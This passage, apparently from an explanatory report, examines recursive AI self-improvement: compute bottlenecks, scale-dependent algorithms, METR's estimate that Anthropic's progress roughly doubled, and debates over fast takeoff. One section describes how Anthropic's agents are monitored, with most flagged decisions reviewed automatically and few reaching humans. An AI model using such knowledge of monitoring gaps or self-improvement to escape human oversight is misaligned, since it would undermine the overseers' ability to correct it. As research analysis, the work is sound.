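| Below 1 | New ideas that get easier to find as technology advances |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would allow human researchers to produce an explosion without any help from AI.

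Neither estimate deserves much confidence. If the basic equation were right, adding training computing to it should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell to about zero. The version with near-frontier experiments has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

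Ho and Whitfill argue for direct experiments because of problems like these. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also check how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making such trials cheaper by using AI agents as the researchers. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Ho and Whitfill concede that a full-scale test needs enough computing power for a full-scale training run, which few organisations have. Even the much smaller ignition test of AIDE² remained inconclusive because further runs would have cost too much.

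### What research computing is used for

Companies already spend most of their research computing on something other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. It also estimated the cost of the final training run for each released model. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips ran for three to five and a half months. It put the total for all the final runs at about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development spending.

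In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found the same pattern as at OpenAI in two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public.

| Company | Research and development computing | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

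The remaining 90 per cent of OpenAI's spending paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that it never released. The figures also measure spending, not calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments make up a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

High spending on experiments suggests that companies find them valuable, though it doesn't prove that AI researchers couldn't manage with fewer. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up roughly two-thirds of research spending. When σ is exactly 1, that share cuts the effective return to a third, so their central estimates of r fall from above 1 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Progress on fixed hardware would then slow even if AI did all the thinking.

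The split between experiments and final runs also seems to change over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These figures extend beyond Whitfill and Wu's data, but they cast doubt on a constant ratio.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

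Even if a system has enough machines for its experiments, its discoveries might need ever larger training runs. An earlier analysis of published language models estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, while the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. The total stayed below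 100-fold even after they added estimates from other research for better data and other untested inventions.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's lead grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By contrast, a Transformer with several components replaced by older versions fell behind a modern one by about the same factor at every size.

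Another gain that grows with scale came from a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. A rule from 2020 favoured larger models, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases model size and data in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well at the small sizes used to derive the older one, but the Chinchilla rule's advantage grows at larger sizes.

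Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to Transformers, with the older rule | 352-fold |
| From the older rule to Chinchilla | 3.7-fold |
| Inventions that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The total efficiency gain is nearly 12 doublings, of which a little over 10, or 88 per cent, depend on scale. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law implies over ten years.

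This makes algorithmic progress hard to measure. In a hypothetical series of Transformers that share one modern design, each trained with more computation than the last, efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Estimates of r that use historical rates of algorithmic progress therefore probably credit research with some gains that came from more computation.

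The general finding is better supported than the 88 per cent figure. The largest model in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the figures for 2023 rely on a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, which might do better with the same effort. The experiments didn't test the effect of training data or include anything invented after 2023, such as recent advances in reinforcement learning.

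### If training compute stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what this could mean for self-improvement. The usual assumption is that capability C equals algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T. They replace it with

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. The units in this table are arbitrary.

| A | T | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
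| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With T fixed at 100, better algorithms help until A reaches 100. After that, they add nothing until the company gets more training compute. One factor in the core loop, capability's response to algorithms, is then zero, so the loop stops no matter how good the AI researchers are.

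The gains from real algorithms don't depend strictly on scale, since Transformers beat LSTMs in small models too. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that research may have favored algorithms that benefit from scale because computing power was growing. Companies expected to have several times as much of it each year, so they looked for algorithms that would use it well and had less reason to look for ones that make the most of a fixed supply. If growth stopped, or if someone told an AI to improve itself on the machines it had, research could turn to small training runs, as it already does in many universities.

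The nanoGPT speedrun offers some support. Contestants who aimed only at a small model cut its training time about 32-fold in two years, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found perhaps a 20-fold gain at small scale over a decade. The comparison is loose, because the speedrun measures time and favours tricks that suit one type of chip. But its Muon optimiser also worked in large models.

Other discoveries would also be easy to miss in small experiments. The Chinchilla rule shows almost no advantage at small sizes, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some useful algorithms might even do worse there. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab reported in 2025 that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and confirm.

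The level at which computing power stops growing also matters. A leading company that had to stop buying chips in 2026 would already have an enormous amount of computing power, and at that scale Transformers have most of the advantage shown in the table. The company could keep that advantage and look for new algorithms that suit the same scale, but it would miss the further gains that existing algorithms deliver as computing power grows.

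### Chips, power and money in 2026

Computing power has so far grown very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing used about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing capacity rose even faster, about 17-fold, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, because newer chips do more with each watt. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and development and the rest to serve customers. Google DeepMind had roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, though each figure could be wrong by several hundred thousand.

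OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The computing power of Google's TPUs shipped through the chip company Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, but demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

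Spending can't keep tripling for long. At that rate, OpenAI's $50 billion would become $1.35 trillion in 2029. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the whole AI industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, and argued that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

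Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and algorithms. It expects the leading systems to reach this limit around 2027. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do. They used METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their model,

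growth of time horizon = *e* × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

where *e* is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the time horizon, and it doubles every 14 months.

They tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly steady rate, as the model requires, although the evidence is limited. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With those figures, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, four years later than if the trend continued. For AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time, the delay would be seven years.

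The forecast depends on an explicit assumption by Whitfill and colleagues that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only explosion from the start. Eth and Davidson's simplest case assumes the opposite, that only the amount of thinking matters.

### Getting more from the same chips

If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company with the same chips may be able to run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, because training a model to a given level takes half the computation. Both inputs would double together, so progress would not be held back even if they were strict complements, and the condition for an explosion would return to r above 1.

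Better algorithms don't allow more experiments if the experiments have to keep up with the best model. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the final training run as much as they improve the experiments. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore stays the same, though each is more advanced. Efficiency in training and in running models may also improve at different rates, since a method that reduces the computing power needed to run a trained model doesn't reduce the computing power needed to train a test model.

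Better researchers might need only smaller tests. If they could reliably predict the result of a full-scale run from one a thousandth the size, the same machines could do a thousand times as many useful experiments. The shorter prompts in AIDE² had a similar effect on a small scale.

New hardware is also making it easier to run experiments that were once considered large. GPT-4's training run took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month, and expected another site to be able to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

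Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that continues, companies will have more and more AI researchers for each experiment they can run, and any shortage of experiments will become harder to avoid.

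## How far AI now drives AI research at the leading companies

The largest self-improvement loops now run inside AI companies, which use their current models to help build the next ones. The current model doesn't itself get better, so the system that improves is the whole company, including its staff. Most of the detailed public evidence concerns Anthropic, which has released figures on its own loop and let METR examine it.

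### What Claude does and what people do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering (writing code, running the machines and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). By spring 2026, Claude did much of the work in both, but people still decided what was worth doing.

| Part of the work | Claude | People |
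| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | Wrote over 80 per cent of merged code | Set goals and directed the work |
| Reviewing code | Checked every proposed change for bugs | Also reviewed changes, and became a bottleneck |
| Running a well-specified experiment | Matched or beat skilled researchers | Chose the experiment |
| Choosing problems, judging which results to trust, abandoning dead ends | Improving, but behind | Led |

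Anthropic tests each new Claude model's experimental skill with the same task. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so a real training run would not become 52 times as fast.

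Claude has also run one open-ended research project from beginning to end, on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized production models.

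Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when one of its researchers took a detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose the next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time.

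Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong, which favours the model. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence because both models took the same test, but with 129 cases it is only just large enough to rule out chance. Claude seems able to catch some of a researcher's mistakes, but that is a much narrower skill than choosing the direction of a research programme.

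Anthropic argues that its research could go much faster even if Claude never became good at choosing directions, because it thinks most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be true of most of the work, but in the nanoGPT speedrun people came up with the deeper ideas, which saved far more time than the agents' adjustments.

### What lines of code leave out

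Anthropic calculated the 80 per cent figure by counting the lines merged into its production code and identifying those Claude had written. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that nobody wrote by hand. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

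Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. People are more likely to take on less important projects when code is easier to produce. Some of the code is also poor. METR reports in a research note that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, even though those changes passed the tests.

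Code output also can't show what made the model better. Even if Mythos Preview was more capable only because Anthropic trained it with more computing power, a graph of code merged per engineer would have shown the same rise after its release.

Much depends on how important code is to research. As an illustration, suppose that research output is proportional to

code^*s* × (everything else)^(1 − *s*)

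Eight times the code doubles research output if *s* is one-third, but raises it by only 23 per cent if *s* is one-tenth. Thomas Kwa's July 2026 note for METR separates researchers' own gain, which he thinks is plausibly above twofold, from the speed of research as a whole. He guessed that researchers' own gain would have to reach about 3.5-fold before research as a whole went twice as fast.

Staff estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased output about fourfold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explained that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be as happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do every kind of work four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely, and his own rough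 guess was about 1.55-fold.

A controlled trial would settle such disagreements, but trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful. METR had been timing software developers on tasks with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that more and more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones who gained least from it. METR also could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

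### From lines of code to whole tasks

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking what share of research and development AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, describes how Anthropic measured the first of these.

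1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part.
4. A separate Claude rated each kind on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

Claude led about 26 per cent of the work that Anthropic measured in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise, which is one level below full autonomy. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

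Counting whole tasks is more informative than counting lines of code because tasks include running experiments and analysing results. However, the ratings came from the same family of models that did the work. AI's share of the work also doesn't measure its share of the progress, since deciding which model to train may take an afternoon and matter more than many bug fixes.

Much of the safety supervision is automatic too. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system blocked about 0.002 per cent of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

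According to OpenAI's July 2026 figure, coding agents' share of its research computing grew 100-fold in six months. The figure measures computing power, not tasks. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. If it started at 0.1 per cent, it reached 10 per cent. The increase shows how quickly OpenAI's researchers took up coding agents, but not how much faster their research went.

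### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

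METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured progress by the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
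| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

A speed-up of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two years at the old rate. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

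METR offers two possible reasons why including other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Unreleased models raised the estimate, which Anthropic had earlier put at about 1.7, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz writes that these newer internal models make it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the rate of progress had not changed. Someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

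All these figures are for well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. A company could progress quickly on such tasks and much more slowly on open-ended research.

Readers also can't check most of the evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the information METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public evidence alone supports anything from a slight speed-up to a nearly threefold one, so a reader who accepts a figure of about two has to trust the people who saw the redacted evidence.

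### The company's own warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up, so it matters to the company whether the speed-up is just below or just above two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when both progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

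Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

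METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's 15 July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from its findings that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

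METR had been much more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

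### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company can speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips, so a faster pace doesn't prove that it is improving itself. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right and Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR calls its judgement very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause.

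One rival explanation is that Anthropic caught up with a change OpenAI had already made. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled in late 2025, possibly for the same reason. Data from Epoch AI fit this explanation, since reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models on several measures.

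METR also thinks that AI was not the main cause in late 2025, but it disagrees about why the faster pace has lasted. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without much help from coding agents, so a lasting speedup doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible. METR had other reasons for its view, but Anthropic redacted them.

The shape of the trend also matters for premise 3. If each gain made the next one easier, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating. According to nostalgebraist, each company's progress sped up once and then continued at a roughly constant rate, though the data are sparse. A single doubling would look the same whether or not the gains were compounding.

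### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works this out in three steps.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each has contributed one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in training compute, algorithms would have to contribute three units. If algorithms had already been contributing two-thirds of the growth, their contribution would need to grow only 2.5-fold. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes a range of two to three.
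2. Algorithms come from researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiple has to keep growing. She guesses that it is now about ten.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. This closely matches Cotra's figure, but staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

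Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that the computing power for experiments did not speed up. He uses a model from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI makes each researcher more productive, the company has more ideas to test and therefore a strong incentive to increase its research compute in the same proportion. By his formula, Anthropic could have doubled its software progress in either of two ways. The last row shows the effect of a tenfold rise in labour.

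| Research labour | Research compute | Software progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 times | No extra | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | No extra | 3.5 times |

Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. Splitting the credit in proportion to the exponents gives AI 55 per cent and compute 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research compute.

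METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this, because experiments use a separate part of the company's compute. But Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives and has not measured it. Anthropic's September breakdown of its compute covers one week in July, so it can't show whether research compute grew faster than before.

His argument also assumes that extra compute stays equally easy to get. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, reports that he thinks this is probably false. Getting more compute for experiments means buying scarce chips or taking them from training and customers. By his numbers, AI's share would return to 80 per cent if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling, though he thinks a smaller rise is more likely. He also quotes an Anthropic researcher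 who felt limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI contributed indirectly to what that compute achieved. METR's 80 per cent may therefore better describe the loop at a company that can keep buying chips. Tadepalli's lower figure is more relevant to a system that has to improve itself on a fixed supply of chips, because it would not have had the compute to run the extra experiments.

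### When AI might do all of it

Forecasts of full automation have different dates partly because they describe different events.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas Kwa, METR | February 2026 | A simple model gives 99 per cent automation of AI research and development in about 2032 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | 60 per cent chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 |
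| Jeff Clune | July 2026 | 50 per cent chance of self-improving AI within five years |
| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | AI leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year |

METR was more cautious about the pace in an older study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. METR thought that if trends held, agents might match human researchers on hard projects lasting months "in under a decade".

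Todd's forecast, which Mowshowitz quotes, extends Anthropic's data on the share of its research that Claude leads. If that share rose from 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, an S-shaped curve through those points would reach about 92 per cent in February 2027, while a steady rise of 25 points every six months would not approach 100 per cent until early 2028. Even then people would still supervise, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

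Cotra looks beyond full automation and writes that, if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling can't establish that acceleration compounds. She regards METR's assessment as the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive in the strict sense. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's figure was well above his forecast. Kwa, by contrast, had written in July that overall research could be twice as fast within about a year.

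Anthropic would take a slowdown in the trends it tracks as evidence against full automation. In *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, the company accepts that research judgement might not improve with more data and computing power, and that chips or electricity might run short. It thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks at revenue instead. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Todd's test is whether Anthropic can keep growing close to tenfold a year once it earns most of the industry's revenue, which would extend the acceleration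 to the industry as a whole.

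## Whether self-improvement becomes general ability

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast covers only tasks that benchmarks can score. Premise 5 is that gains of this kind spread from narrow skills to general ability. Testing it requires a definition of generality, and the two best-known formal definitions measure quite different things.

### Doing well in many environments

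*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards and reacts to its actions, such as a game or a puzzle. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score.

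Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there were only three environments.

| Environment | Length | Weight | Chess program earns | Simple learner earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of two buttons pays | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A light shows which button pays | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 20 bits | about 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

The simple learner only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation, yet it scores about 0.03, compared with about 0.000001 for the chess program. Legg and Hutter rank such a learner above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, for the same reason. They note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

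AlphaZero's finished chess network would do as badly as Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The method that trained it is more general, since it also mastered shogi and Go, but it needs the exact rules and a huge number of practice games. Legg and Hutter's agent gets neither and has to learn an unknown environment while acting in it. A current language model would probably score far above AlphaZero and Deep Blue, because it can guess the pattern in a series of observations and try something else if the guess fails.

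Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects as a basis for defining intelligence. Under these weights, skill at running a hospital would add almost nothing to a system's score, because the task would take a very long program to describe.

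### Learning new skills efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring performance at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy any amount of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

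value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet measures the last three quantities relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- *Priors* are the relevant information that the system has before it starts.
- *Experience* is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while learning.
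- *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the solution is missing from both the starting system and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

Preparing for unfamiliar cases takes more than finding the shortest rule that fits past data, as one of Chollet's examples of generalisation difficulty shows. A system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the answer of the nearest one gets this right.

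Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.8, their scores are 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The first is three times as intelligent on this task, though a test of their final skill would show no difference.

By this definition, AlphaZero's chess network has skill but no intelligence, because Chollet treats such a network as the product of an intelligent process. The training method has some intelligence, but it learns only a small range of games and needs far more practice than a person does.

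A language model's score depends on whether its learning is counted from the untrained network or from the finished model. In the first case, its experience includes much of what people have written. In the second, the task-relevant part of that text belongs to its priors instead. The model therefore gets little credit for answering an exam question like thousands it has already seen, and a lot for solving an unfamiliar puzzle after a few examples.

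Chollet also denies that any mind is general in an absolute sense. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. He therefore measures AI against the range of tasks that people can learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

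Strong AI is defined by how well a system performs, but how efficiently the system learns new skills, which is Chollet's measure of intelligence, matters more for getting there. A self-improvement loop can raise a system's score by making it more skilled at the tasks it practises or by making it a better learner, and only better learning would help with tasks outside the loop.

### A few deep insights or a great deal of content

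Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length, on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, about whether a small system could become a better learner so quickly that it overtook everyone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a single AI's ability to jump within weeks or hours, while Hanson expected progress to be spread across many teams.

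Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary he wrote after the 2011 debate, reduces the dispute to how powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are, and whether they come in large chunks. If a few large, powerful insights remain, a team that finds one could build an AI that finds the next one sooner than all its rivals together. That AI might start with almost no knowledge and know more than the rest of the world within weeks. If intelligence instead consists mostly of accumulated knowledge and many small skills, no team could get so far ahead.

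Hanson listed six reasons Yudkowsky gave for believing in powerful insights, and answered each.

| Yudkowsky's evidence | Hanson's answer |
| --- | --- |
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Brain chemistry, choice of partners or overlap between tasks could explain this |
| Human reasoning has many specific flaws | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and the flaws may do little harm in real decisions |
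| Humans completely outcompeted chimpanzees | Humans accumulated insights through culture, which pays off only above a threshold |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Many humans can't either, and chimpanzees mostly refuse to follow orders |
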